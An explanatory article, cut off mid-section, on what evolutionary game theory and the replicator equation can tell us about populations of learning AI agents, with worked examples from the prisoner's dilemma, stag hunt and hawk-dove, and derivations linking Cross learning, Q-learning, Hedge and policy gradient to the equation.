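# What evolutionary game theory models can and cannot tell us about learning AI populations

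## What is an evolutionary game model, and what would it describe in a population of AI systems?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how the shares of strategies in a population change as those with higher payoffs spread. It began in biology. Males of many species fight by rules that seldom cause serious injury. Some snakes wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer crash antlers but hold off when a rival turns away. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked whether selection on individuals, rather than for the good of the species, could produce such restraint. They programmed five fighting strategies, simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing and compared the average payoffs. Hawk, which always fights all-out, averaged −19.5 against other Hawks, while Mouse, which retreats from any dangerous attack, averaged 19.5 against Hawks. A rare Mouse would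 therefore spread in a population of Hawks.

Economists and social scientists adopted evolutionary game theory to study behaviour that people copy from each other. Computer scientists now apply it to AI agents that learn, to try to predict whether they will cooperate, fight or settle into stable behaviour. The accuracy of these predictions depends heavily on what counts as the "population", which the mathematics does not specify.

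### Three games

In this literature, a game is a table of payoffs. Two players each choose an action without seeing the other's choice, and the table lists what each earns. In the table below, each number is the payoff to the player named first.

| Game | A meets A | A meets B | B meets A | B meets B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (A = cooperate, B = defect) | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt (A = stag, B = hare) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
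| Hawk-dove (A = hawk, B = dove) | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) uses payoffs under which a player who defects earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they earn 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have earned by cooperating.

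The stag hunt is more about trust. Two hunters who pursue the stag together catch it and earn 2 each, while a hunter who pursues it alone catches nothing. Either hunter can instead catch a hare, worth 1, without help. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) uses this version but lets the stag's value be any number above 1.

In the hawk-dove game, two players compete for food worth 2. Two doves share it, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight. If each hawk is equally likely to win the food or be injured, and an injury reduces a player's payoff by 4, each hawk's expected payoff from a fight is (2 − 4)/2 = −1. A player therefore does best by playing dove against a hawk and hawk against a dove.

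### The replicator equation

Take a very large population in which every member always plays one strategy and meets the others at random. Write xᵢ for the share of members playing strategy i, fᵢ for the average payoff they earn, and φ for the average payoff across the whole population. The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker published in 1978, is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − φ)

A strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the average and shrinks when it is below, at a rate proportional to the difference.

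In the stag hunt, let x be the share of stag hunters. A stag hunter meets another with probability x and so earns 2x on average, while a hare hunter always earns 1. If 60 per cent of the population hunts stag, stag hunters earn 1.2 on average, hare hunters earn 1, and the population average is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.12. The share of stag hunters then rises at a rate of 0.6 × (1.2 − 1.12) = 0.048 per unit of time. As it rises, stag hunters earn more, and the population moves towards everyone hunting stag. If the share starts at 40 per cent instead, stag hunters earn 0.8 against a population average of 0.92. Their share changes at a rate of 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.92) = −0.048, and stag hunting dies out. At exactly one half, the two strategies earn the same and the shares stay constant, but any small change sends the population towards all stag or all hare.

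Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give the balance point for any game with two strategies. With payoffs a, b, c and d in the order of the table's columns, it lies at

x* = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d)

For the stag hunt this gives 1/2. It also gives 1/2 for hawk-dove, but there the balance is stable. Hawks earn more than doves when hawks are rare and less when they are common, because they then often injure each other, so the population returns to an even mix from either side. The prisoner's dilemma has no such point between 0 and 1. Cooperators earn 3x and defectors earn 1 + 4x, which is always more, so cooperation declines from any starting population that includes a defector.

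The replicator equation does not require births and deaths. The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) starts from generations, where each strategy's next share is its present share times its payoff divided by the average payoff. It then reaches the equation by assuming that the change per generation is small. But the economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that imitation leads to the same equation. Each agent picks another at random, compares payoffs, and, if the other earned more, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap. Models of this kind are called *imitation dynamics*. *Agent-based models vs ODE models*, a textbook chapter, lists six distinct models of imitating agents that on average follow the replicator equation, up to a change of speed. Observing that a population follows the equation is therefore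 not enough to tell which rule its members use.

The assumption that players meet at random also affects the outcome. In the early 1990s, Nowak and May put players of the prisoner's dilemma on a square grid and let each play only its neighbours. For some payoffs, cooperators and defectors coexisted, even though defection was still the better choice in every encounter.

### Strategies that resist invasion

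Maynard Smith and Price also wanted a test that could be run on a payoff table without following a population through time. Their answer was the evolutionarily stable strategy: one such that, if most of a population plays it, no rare mutant does better. Write π(s | t) for the payoff of playing s against t. A strategy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy m, either

- π(s | s) > π(m | s), or
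- π(s | s) = π(m | s) and π(s | m) > π(m | m).

The second line covers mutants that do as well against the majority strategy as it does against itself. These mutants must do worse against each other than the majority strategy does against them, or they could accumulate by chance.

Defection passes the test in the prisoner's dilemma, because a defector among defectors earns 1 and a cooperator would earn 0. In the stag hunt, both stag and hare pass. In hawk-dove, neither pure strategy passes, because a dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks earn −1, and a hawk among doves earns 2 while the doves earn 1. The stable strategy is to play hawk half the time. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

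Every evolutionarily stable strategy is also a stable resting point of the replicator equation, as Bloembergen and colleagues note, so people often use the two ideas interchangeably. But the stability is only local. In the stag hunt, hare hunting survives the arrival of a few stag hunters but collapses if more than half the population switches to stag at once. Testing for evolutionary stability also doesn't show how the population reached its current state, which is most of what we would want to know about the stag hunt.

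### Finite populations

The replicator equation describes an infinite population, in which luck averages out. Luck still matters in a population of twenty or a hundred agents, so modellers usually describe selection there with the Moran process. At each step, the model picks one agent to copy, with probability proportional to payoff, and another to remove, with all agents equally likely. The copy replaces the removed agent. Modellers normally reduce the effect of payoffs by setting an agent's weight in the first draw to 1 − w + w × payoff, where w measures how much the game, rather than pure chance, influences which agent is copied.

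Without mutation, such a population always ends up uniform. Fixation occurs when one strategy takes over a whole finite population, and the fixation probability is the chance that this happens starting from a single mutant. If the mutant has no advantage or disadvantage, the probability is 1/N in a population of N. For a mutant with a constant relative reproductive rate r, *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* gives (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N). In a population of 100, a mutant with a 10 per cent advantage takes over about 9 per cent of the time, which is nine times as often as a mutant with no advantage, but it still usually disappears.

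In games, a mutant's advantage depends on the strategies others play, so its chance of taking over is calculated differently. Traulsen and Hauert derive a one-third rule for games with a tipping point, the share of the population above which a strategy tends to spread. When selection is weak and the population is large, a lone mutant has a better than 1/N chance of taking over only if its strategy's tipping point is below one third. The tipping point in the stag hunt above is one half, so a single stag hunter among hare hunters does worse than a neutral mutant, and so does a single hare hunter among stag hunters. If the stag payoff is s, the tipping point is 1/s, so s would have to exceed 3 for a lone stag hunter to have better odds than a neutral mutant.

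Models of imitation in finite populations mostly use the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics. An agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model and copies the role model's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff gap))

where the gap is the role model's payoff minus the agent's own. With β = 1 and a gap of 1 the probability is 0.73. If the role model earned 1 less, the agent still copies with probability 0.27, so mistakes are built in. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and at very high β it always copies whoever earned more.

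Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, applied this rule to all three games. The results differed most from the replicator equation in hawk-dove, which they call the snowdrift game. The equation predicts a permanent mixture, but in a finite population without mutation, one strategy is certain to take over eventually. With 20 agents and β = 0.1, the dove-like strategy took over only about 2 per cent of the time across a wide range of starting mixes. However, the expected time until one strategy takes over grows exponentially with population size, so a large population stays mixed for longer than anyone would observe it. As N grows, the finite models converge on the deterministic one. In simulations that Traulsen and Hauert ran of a game with one dominant strategy, separate runs diverged widely with 100 agents and hardly at all with 10,000.

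### What a learning agent is

None of the agents described so far learns in the usual AI sense. Each either keeps one strategy for life or replaces its whole strategy with another agent's.

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action given what the agent has observed. In a game played once, there is nothing to observe, so a policy for the stag hunt is a single number, the probability p of hunting stag. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought high rewards.

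Policy gradient training changes a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. Suppose the agent hunts stag with probability p and the other player does so with probability q. The agent's expected reward is 2q from stag and 1 from hare, so its overall expected reward is 2pq + (1 − p). The slope of this with respect to p is 2q − 1, so training raises p when q is above one half and lowers it when q is below one half, the same tipping point as in the replicator equation. This calculation treats q as a constant, although the other player may be learning too. A naive learner improves its own reward while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. Opponent shaping instead takes into account how an agent's own behaviour changes what the other agents learn.

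A Q-learning agent instead keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and, after each play, moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it received. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that values stag at 1.2 and receives nothing lowers its estimate to 1.08. In games with several stages, the agent also counts the discounted value of where the action leads. It often chooses between actions by Boltzmann exploration, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(estimate/τ), where the temperature τ sets how much the agent experiments. With two actions, the probability of choosing one is 1/(1 + exp(−gap/τ)), where the gap is its estimate minus the other's. This has the same form as the Fermi rule with β = 1/τ, but the gap in the Fermi rule is between what two agents earned, while a Q-learning agent compares its own estimates and need never find out what anyone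 else earned.

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The program describes the situation to the model in words, reads the reply and carries out the action that the reply names. The model's parameters usually stay fixed during play. Its behaviour changes from one round to the next because the text it receives changes, and that text may include a record of earlier rounds. It is not obvious that such an agent has a "strategy" in the sense of the payoff table.

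### Two readings of the same equation

Maynard Smith and Price had already found an ambiguity that matters much more for AI than for deer. In a second model, contestants could not injure each other and the more persistent one won. The only stable outcome was a particular distribution of persistence times. They concluded that a stable population either contains individuals with different fixed habits or consists of individuals who each vary from contest to contest, but the mathematics does not distinguish between the two cases.

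One way to apply the replicator equation to AI systems is the within-agent reading, which uses it to describe how one agent's action probabilities change as it learns. Bloembergen and colleagues map the terms so that the population becomes a single agent, the types become that agent's actions, the shares become its policy, and fitness becomes reward. A stag share of 0.6 then means that one agent hunts stag on 60 per cent of occasions. The shares change through that agent's learning, with no reproduction or copying between agents. For some simple learning rules, there is a proof that the policy follows the equation when the learning steps are small enough.

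In the between-agent reading, the replicator equation or imitation describes how the shares of different agents in a population change. A stag share of 0.6 means that 60 out of 100 agents always hunt stag, and this share changes only if some agents replace others or copy their strategies. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies the replicator equation at this level. Its "strategies" are whole policies, and its payoff matrix lists what each policy earns against the others.

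A large collection of AI agents does not always call for the between-agent reading. Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 agents who met in random pairs and adjusted their own policies after every meeting. No agent died or copied another, and the researchers contrast their set-up with genetic evolution on this ground. The agents form a population in the everyday sense, but the equation, if it applies, applies within each agent separately. Whether the population's average behaviour also follows the equation is a further question.

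The two readings need different evidence. To support the within-agent reading, a researcher has to show that training changes an agent's action probabilities in the way the equation requires. This is a fact about an algorithm, so a proof or a simulation can settle it. To support the between-agent reading, a researcher needs records showing which agents people or programs copy, which they retire, and whether payoffs in the game drive those choices. A learning curve that fits the equation, however closely, is not evidence that AI systems displace one another by payoff. *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, an introduction for computer scientists, points out that artificial agents do not usually replicate, so results about replicators do not directly apply to them.

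### What the model takes for granted

Under either reading, the equation is valid for a real system only if four assumptions hold, at least roughly.

The modeller has to fix the list of strategies in advance. In the replicator equation, a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, so defection can never appear in a prisoner's dilemma population made up entirely of cooperators. *Evolutionary Games and the Replicator Dynamics* (Mendoza-Palacios and Hernández-Lerma, 2024) extends the equation from short lists to continuous ranges of strategies, such as those in models of competing firms, but the modeller still has to specify the range beforehand. A language-model agent can reply with a proposal that the modeller did not include.

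The modeller also has to know the payoffs, and those payoffs alone must decide what spreads. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, argue that biologists have neglected the second condition. In their example, the payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperators die out when both types grow equally fast apart from the game. But if cooperators have a 50 per cent higher growth rate for reasons unrelated to the game, they coexist with defectors and make up about 18 per cent of the population. Similarly, if operators choose AI models by price or speed, a model can earn less than its rivals in every game and still spread.

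The replicator equation assumes that change comes in small steps. Suppose instead that every hawk-dove player looks at one random member of the population each round and copies that member's strategy if it earns more than their own. From 40 per cent hawks, hawks earn more, and their share jumps to 64 per cent. Doves then earn more, so the hawk share drops to 41 per cent, and the next round takes it to 65. The replicator equation predicts a smooth approach to one half. This population has the same payoffs and copies in the same direction, but it overshoots every time and never settles. A large learning rate can make a single agent's policy overshoot in the same way.

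Finally, strategies must spread by payoff in the particular way the equation describes, because other sensible-looking rules give different results. The replicator equation eliminates any strategy that is worse than some alternative in every situation, provided all strategies are present at the start. Hofbauer and Sandholm showed in 2011 that such a strategy can survive when agents compare their strategy with all the available alternatives and switch only to better ones, even though this rule sounds more rational. For example, a "feeble twin" of paper, which always earns slightly less than paper, can survive indefinitely when added to a version of rock-paper-scissors.

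Copying by payoff also assumes that a strategy that works well for one agent would work well for the agent copying it. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, study populations whose members differ in what they contribute and earn, and they point out that copying can then leave an agent worse off. In the Moran process, the agent cannot refuse the change. They call payoff-based copying rules, including the Fermi rule, extrinsic because agents look at what others earn. Under an intrinsic rule, an agent judges a change of strategy by its own actual or possible payoffs. A reinforcement learner that adjusts to its own rewards and never sees those of other agents is much closer to the intrinsic kind.

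## When does a learning algorithm follow the replicator equation?

An agent that learns only from its own rewards can still follow the replicator equation. The simplest rule that does so is Cross learning, which the economist John Cross published in 1973 as a model of economic behaviour. In 1997 Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved that, when the learning steps are very small, this rule changes an agent's action probabilities as the replicator equation predicts. Their proof is the basis of the within-agent reading.

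### Cross learning

Write xᵢ for the probability that the agent plays action i. After playing action i and receiving a reward r between 0 and 1, a Cross learner

- raises xᵢ by αr(1 − xᵢ), and
- lowers the probability xₖ of every other action k by αrxₖ,

where α is the step size. The gain and the losses cancel, so the probabilities still add up to 1. No reward ever lowers the probability of the action that earned it. Even a poor action gains when the agent plays it, and it loses ground overall only because better actions gain more per play.

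To find the average effect of one play, let fᵢ be the expected reward of action i against the other agents' current policies. With probability xᵢ the agent plays i, and xᵢ then rises by αfᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average. With probability xₖ it plays some other action k, and xᵢ falls by αfₖxᵢ on average. The expected change in xᵢ is therefore

xᵢ · αfᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − Σₖ≠ᵢ xₖ · αfₖxᵢ = αxᵢ (fᵢ − Σₖ xₖfₖ) = αxᵢ (fᵢ − φ)

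The last sum runs over all actions, including i, so it is the agent's average reward φ. Apart from the factor α, this is the replicator equation. The factor xᵢ appears in the population version because a common strategy has more members to reproduce or be copied, and it appears here because the agent tries a more probable action more often.

Suppose two agents play the stag hunt with its payoffs halved, so that they lie between 0 and 1. Each hunts stag with probability 0.6, and α is 0.01. If both hunt stag, each agent's stag probability rises to 0.604. If an agent hunts stag alone, it earns nothing and its stag probability stays at 0.6. If it hunts hare, it earns 0.5 and its stag probability falls to 0.597. The average change, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.36 × 0.004 − 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.00024. The formula gives the same number, 0.01 × 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.56).

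Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mutation-bias learning* that rewards need only be bounded and non-negative, rather than between 0 and 1, provided the steps are small enough. If some payoffs are negative, a modeller can add a constant to all of them, and the constant cancels in fᵢ − φ. But it also makes every reinforcement larger, so the learning becomes noisier.

### How long the match lasts

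A single play can move the policy in the wrong direction, so the theorem relies on many small steps to average out the randomness. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the exact condition. As the step size α goes to zero, with time measured in units of 1/α plays, the learning process converges to the solution of the replicator equation over any fixed finite time. With α = 0.001, one unit of time is 1,000 plays. Making α 100 times smaller makes the typical random deviation over one unit of time about ten times smaller.

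The order of the two limits matters because the theorem applies to a fixed length of time as the step size shrinks to zero. If the step size stays fixed and the agent keeps playing, the theorem gives no guarantee, and the long-run behaviour can be completely different from that of the replicator equation.

Suppose that action A always gives a payoff of 0.6 and action B always gives 0.5. Under the replicator equation, the agent converges to A from any starting policy that gives A some probability. An actual Cross learner can fail to do so. If its step size is 0.1 and a run of luck has left it playing B 90 per cent of the time, each further play of B cuts the probability of A by 5 per cent, and the chance that it never plays A again is about 13 per cent. With a step size of 0.01, the chance from the same position is about one in a billion, so small steps make this failure rare but not impossible.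 If every payoff is above zero, the chance that the agents will each repeat one action for ever never falls below some fixed minimum, so given unlimited time they are certain to end up doing so.

The contrast is sharpest in matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Under the replicator equation, the two policies circle for ever around the point where both play heads half the time. Nothing pulls them towards or away from that point, so random steps accumulate, and Bauer and colleagues note that Cross learning quickly leaves the predicted path. Eventually each agent stops trying one of its actions.

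One remedy is to let the steps shrink as the agent gains experience. In *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement*, Ianni (2012) studies a rule by economists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth that does this automatically. She describes it as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour per action. The agent draws a colour, plays that action and adds one ball of that colour for each unit of payoff it receives. With a payoff of 1, the step is 1/11 when the urn holds 10 balls and 1/1,001 when it holds 1,000.

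Ianni's guarantee concerns strict Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent could earn more by changing only its own. It is strict if any agent that did so would earn less. Ianni proved that if all payoffs are positive, the agents have been learning for long enough, and their play is already close to a strict equilibrium, they reach it with probability as close to one as desired. The replicator equation then describes all of their future play, rather than only a finite stretch. The result does not cover agents that start far from an equilibrium.

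### Q-learning adds exploration

Q-learning reaches the equation by a different route, through the agent's estimates of its actions' worth. Karl Tuyls, Katja Verbeeck and Tom Lenaerts worked out the limit in 2003 for agents that use Boltzmann exploration, also called softmax, at a constant temperature τ. Their result is easiest to see through the ratio of two action probabilities. Under softmax,

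ln(xᵢ/xₖ) = (Qᵢ − Qₖ)/τ

where Qᵢ is the estimate for action i. If small steps of size α move every estimate towards its action's current expected reward, Qᵢ changes at the rate α(fᵢ − Qᵢ). Substituting this into the ratio gives

d/dt ln(xᵢ/xₖ) = (α/τ)(fᵢ − fₖ) − α ln(xᵢ/xₖ)

The first term is the replicator equation at a speed of α/τ. The second pulls the probabilities back towards equality, and does so harder the further apart they are. Written for a single action, as Bloembergen and colleagues give it, the equation is

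dxᵢ/dt = (α/τ) xᵢ(fᵢ − φ) − αxᵢ (ln xᵢ − Σₖ xₖ ln xₖ)

The exploration term works like mutation in a population because it keeps bringing back actions that selection would remove. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) treats the term as a change to the payoffs, so that the Q-learner follows the plain replicator equation in a game where rare actions earn a bonus. At temperature 1, an action played 1 per cent of the time earns about 4.6 more than it would if the agent always played it.

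Exploration changes where learning stops. The two terms cancel when each xᵢ is proportional to exp(fᵢ/τ). In a social dilemma, for example, an agent can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other player 3. Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 whatever the other player does, so the replicator equation drives cooperation to zero. Q-learners instead settle at a cooperation probability of 1/(1 + exp(1/τ)), which is about 12 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and about 27 per cent at a temperature of 1. This probability does not depend on how much the other player gains. Exploration alone produces this cooperation, which an observer might otherwise attribute to reciprocity or trust.

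Yuzuru Sato and James Crutchfield published an equation of the same form in 2003 for agents that gradually forget. Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2018) describe the learning rule in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*. After each round, the agent reduces every action's score by a fraction α, then adds the payoff that action would have earned against the opponent's move. It chooses its next action with probability proportional to exp(β × score). The ratio α/β acts as the temperature. Without forgetting (α = 0), the exploration term vanishes, leaving the replicator equation.

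These agents update every action's score after every round. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the score of the action it just played, so its scores for rarely played actions go out of date and its path departs from the equation. In 2010 Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls proposed frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which divides the size of each update by the probability of playing that action. An action played a tenth of the time then gets updates ten times as large, so on average all the scores move at the same speed.

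Researchers disagree about how well established this match is. Bloembergen and colleagues report that the adjusted algorithm follows the equation precisely, and Garrido-Merchán lists the limit as a theorem. Bauer and colleagues object that the published derivations are heuristic, partly because they replace random rewards with their averages. Dividing by a small probability also magnifies the randomness in a single reward. The equation is therefore a well-motivated approximation for Q-learning, but the support for it is weaker than the theorem for Cross learning.

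### Hedge and natural policy gradient

Hedge, or multiplicative weights, is a standard algorithm for making repeated choices when the agent finds out afterwards what every option would have paid. It keeps a running total yᵢ of what each action would have earned and plays action i with probability proportional to exp(yᵢ). Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, study it in continuous time, where each total grows at the rate fᵢ. Differentiating the probabilities gives

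dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (dyᵢ/dt − Σₖ xₖ dyₖ/dt) = xᵢ (fᵢ − φ)

Hedge follows the replicator equation with no exploration term. It adds up payoffs without limit, whereas a Q-learner's estimates level off near the expected rewards. If one action keeps a small advantage, Hedge's probability of choosing it therefore approaches 1, while a Q-learner continues to try the others.

In practice, Hedge works in steps. Each step multiplies the weight of each action by exp(η × payoff), where η is the step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the original stag hunt, with both agents at 0.6 and η = 0.1, one step based on expected payoffs takes the stag probability to 0.6048, the same value the replicator equation gives to four decimal places. If the agent sees only the payoff of the action it played, it can divide that payoff by the action's probability to get an estimate that is correct on average but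 noisier.

Natural policy gradient arrives at the same flow from policy gradient training. Suppose the agent has one parameter θᵢ per action and plays action i with probability proportional to exp(θᵢ). The slope of its expected reward with respect to θᵢ is xᵢ(fᵢ − φ), and ordinary softmax policy gradient moves each parameter by this amount, which produces a different flow. The natural version, which Sham Kakade introduced to reinforcement learning in 2001, measures the length of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities instead of the parameters. It moves in the direction v that solves

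Σₖ Fᵢₖvₖ = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ)

where F is the Fisher information matrix, with entries xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on the diagonal and −xᵢxₖ elsewhere. Setting vᵢ = fᵢ makes the left-hand side xᵢfᵢ − xᵢ Σₖ xₖfₖ, which is the right-hand side. Each parameter thus grows at the rate fᵢ, exactly as Hedge's totals do. (Adding the same constant to every vᵢ also solves the equation, but it leaves the policy unchanged.) Garrido-Merchán's table of algorithms pairs Hedge with softmax policy gradient in general, but only the natural version gives the exact match. It also depends on having a separate parameter for each action. In a neural network, one parameter usually affects many actions in many situations.

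These algorithms can behave differently at the step sizes people use, even though they share a limit. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare Hedge with a biological model and a model of imitation, all of which have the replicator equation as their limit. With larger steps, the three can behave in drastically different ways, including chaotically, even in games with two players and two actions.

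### Two learners need two equations

In the stag hunt examples above, both agents had the same policy. Separate learners usually have different policies, and each one's rewards depend on the other's policy instead of its own, so each agent needs a separate replicator equation. Evolutionary theorists call this the two-population equation because it also describes two species, such as predators and prey, whose members interact only with the other species.

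The change overturns the prediction for hawk-dove. In a single population where a share x plays hawk, the payoffs from the previous section give

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

and the population settles at half hawks. For two learners who play hawk with probabilities x and y, the equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)
dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

Half and half is still a resting point, but an unstable one. Suppose the first agent plays hawk 51 per cent of the time and the second 49 per cent. The first agent's opponent plays hawk less than half the time, so hawk has a higher payoff than dove for the first agent, and x rises. The second agent's opponent plays hawk more than half the time, so y falls. The gap widens until the first agent always plays hawk and the second always plays dove. A single population returns to half and half because extra hawks meet each other more often, which lowers the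 payoff to hawk. That doesn't happen here because each agent plays only against the other.

At half and half, each agent earns 0.5 on average. After the split, the hawk earns 2 and the dove earns nothing, so the pair's total payoff doubles but is divided as unequally as the game allows. Someone who applied the one-population equation to two trading programs would predict frequent fights between equals, whereas the two-population equation predicts that one program will permanently dominate the other without any fights.

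If both agents start with exactly the same policy, the equations keep them equal and lead both to play hawk half the time and dove half the time. In simulations by Realpe-Gomez and colleagues, learning agents did not stay equal. Both began by playing hawk 10 per cent of the time and updated their scores only after a batch of rounds. At first both became more aggressive, as the equation predicts. Then sampling errors made them slightly different, and the difference grew until one, at random, became a hawk and the other a dove. Larger batches reduced the noise but only postponed the split. The delay grew with the logarithm of the batch size, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount of time.

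Exploration can keep both agents at half and half, which is stable under the Q-learning equation with these payoffs when the temperature is above 0.5. At a temperature of 0.25 the agents split, with one playing hawk about 98 per cent of the time and the other about 2 per cent. Hussain and colleagues show that the equation leads to a single resting point in any game if the temperature is above δ(N − 1), where N is the number of agents and δ is the most that one agent can change another's reward for a given action by switching its own. In this game the formula requires a temperature above 3, six times the 0.5 needed here.

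The one-population equation remains correct for self-play in which one policy controls both sides, because x and y are then always equal. With the same payoffs, hawk-dove can therefore end in an even mixture or a fixed hierarchy, depending on how a developer organises training.

The outcome changes less in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, both learners still end up defecting. In the stag hunt, they end up hunting stag if their starting probabilities of doing so add up to more than 1, so an agent that starts out likely to hunt stag can draw in one that doesn't. The hawk-dove result follows a general rule that Bauer and colleagues cite. When each agent has its own replicator equation, an equilibrium in which every agent keeps using all its actions cannot attract nearby policies. An evolutionarily stable mixture, which attracts nearby states in a single population, therefore does not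 attract the policies of separate learners.

### Simulated learning laid over the equations

With two agents and two actions, a point in a square represents both policies, so researchers can draw the replicator equation as a field of arrows and plot simulated learning paths over it. Bloembergen and colleagues did this for pairs of Cross learners with a step size of 0.001, starting from several policies. The paths followed the arrows closely in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and matching pennies.

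They also plotted frequency-adjusted Q-learners. In matching pennies, where Cross learners circle, the Q-learners spiralled in to the centre, as the exploration term implies. A lenient version, which collects several rewards for an action and learns only from the highest, reached the stag outcome from more starting points because an occasional failed hunt no longer counted against stag. A lenient learner also drew an ordinary opponent towards stag. Each agent followed the equation for its own learning rule, so the method also works when agents learn in different ways.

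These plots are good evidence that the derivations contain no large mistake. They are weaker evidence about learning in general, because the researchers compared paths and arrows by eye, used very small steps and chose games in which the policies move on a flat square, where smooth paths cannot become very complicated. Most of the games also had only one situation. For games with several, a 2009 model by Daniel Hennes and colleagues gives each situation its own replicator equation and scales that equation's speed by how often play visits the situation. This model matched simple learners much better than an earlier one that switched abruptly between equations.

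### Mutation-bias learning

Bauer and colleagues wanted an algorithm whose link to an evolutionary equation they could prove with random rewards included. Mutation-bias learning is Cross learning with one addition. After each play, the agent also moves every xᵢ by αM(cᵢ − xᵢ), where c is a fixed policy that gives every action some probability and M sets the strength of the pull towards it. An action that has almost disappeared still gets a small push upwards, so the agent can no longer lock in for ever. The limiting equation is

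dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ) + M(cᵢ − xᵢ)

which biologists know as a replicator-mutator equation. The price is a small bias. In the dilemma where cooperating always costs 1, M = 0.05 and an even c leave about 2.4 per cent cooperation. A smaller M brings the resting point closer to the true equilibrium but makes learning slower.

Their first proof, like the one for Cross learning, shows that over any finite time the process converges to the replicator equation as the steps shrink. Their second shows that in "stable" games, which include all zero-sum games (those where one side's gain is the other's loss), the agents' policies keep returning to any chosen neighbourhood of the Nash equilibrium, if M and the step size are suitably small. The policies may leave the neighbourhood in between, but the result holds for fixed steps and unlimited time, the conditions under which Cross learning fails.

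The experiments show why a proof is useful. On matching pennies, mutation-bias learning took about 500,000 plays to settle, and three more complicated algorithms, including frequency-adjusted Q-learning, were between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. All four also learned ordinary rock-paper-scissors. With five actions instead of three, some runs of frequency-adjusted Q-learning stopped approaching the equilibrium. With nine, only mutation-bias learning approached it reliably, after about 900,000 plays. Bauer and colleagues accept that the other three algorithms might work with different settings, but nobody has a theory for finding those settings.

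In a three-player version of matching pennies, all four algorithms failed to converge and went into what looked like a repeating orbit. Under the equation for mutation-bias learning, the equilibrium is unstable when mutation is weak, which explains that algorithm's failure.

### Algorithms, equations and conditions

In the table, R stands for the replicator term xᵢ(fᵢ − φ) and E for the exploration term −xᵢ(ln xᵢ − Σₖ xₖ ln xₖ). Each agent has its own equation, in which fᵢ is calculated against the other agents' current policies. All entries are for games with a single situation and a fixed list of actions.

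| Algorithm | Limiting equation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cross learning | R | Rewards bounded and non-negative; step size goes to zero; finite time only |
| Erev–Roth urn learning | R, at a speed that differs between agents | Positive payoffs; steps shrink with experience; long-run match proved near strict equilibria |
| Hedge (multiplicative weights) | R | Small steps; agent sees or estimates the payoff of every action |
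| Natural policy gradient with softmax | R | Small steps; accurate gradients; one parameter per action |
| Scores with forgetting | βR + αE | Weak response to scores (small β); large batches of rounds; agent sees the payoff of every action |
| Frequency-adjusted Q-learning with softmax | (α/τ)R + αE | Small steps; constant temperature; derivation heuristic when rewards are random |
| Ordinary Q-learning with softmax | (α/τ)R + αE, approximately | As above, but estimates for rare actions lag behind |
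| Mutation-bias learning | R + M(cᵢ − xᵢ) | Rewards bounded and non-negative; match over finite time as steps go to zero; repeated return to near equilibrium proved for stable games |

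## How does ordinary gradient training depart from the replicator equation?

Hedge and natural policy gradient follow the replicator equation, but ordinary softmax policy gradient, the version most people use, does not. It also moves towards higher expected reward, but it learns about rare actions much more slowly. Often this only delays the outcome that the replicator equation predicts, but sometimes it leads to a different one. Neural networks add further departures, which can also either delay the outcome or change it.

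### The extra factor

As before, the agent has a score θᵢ for each action and plays action i with probability xᵢ, proportional to exp(θᵢ). A small increase in θᵢ raises xᵢ at the rate xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) and lowers every other xₖ at the rate xᵢxₖ. The slope of the expected reward φ with respect to θᵢ is therefore

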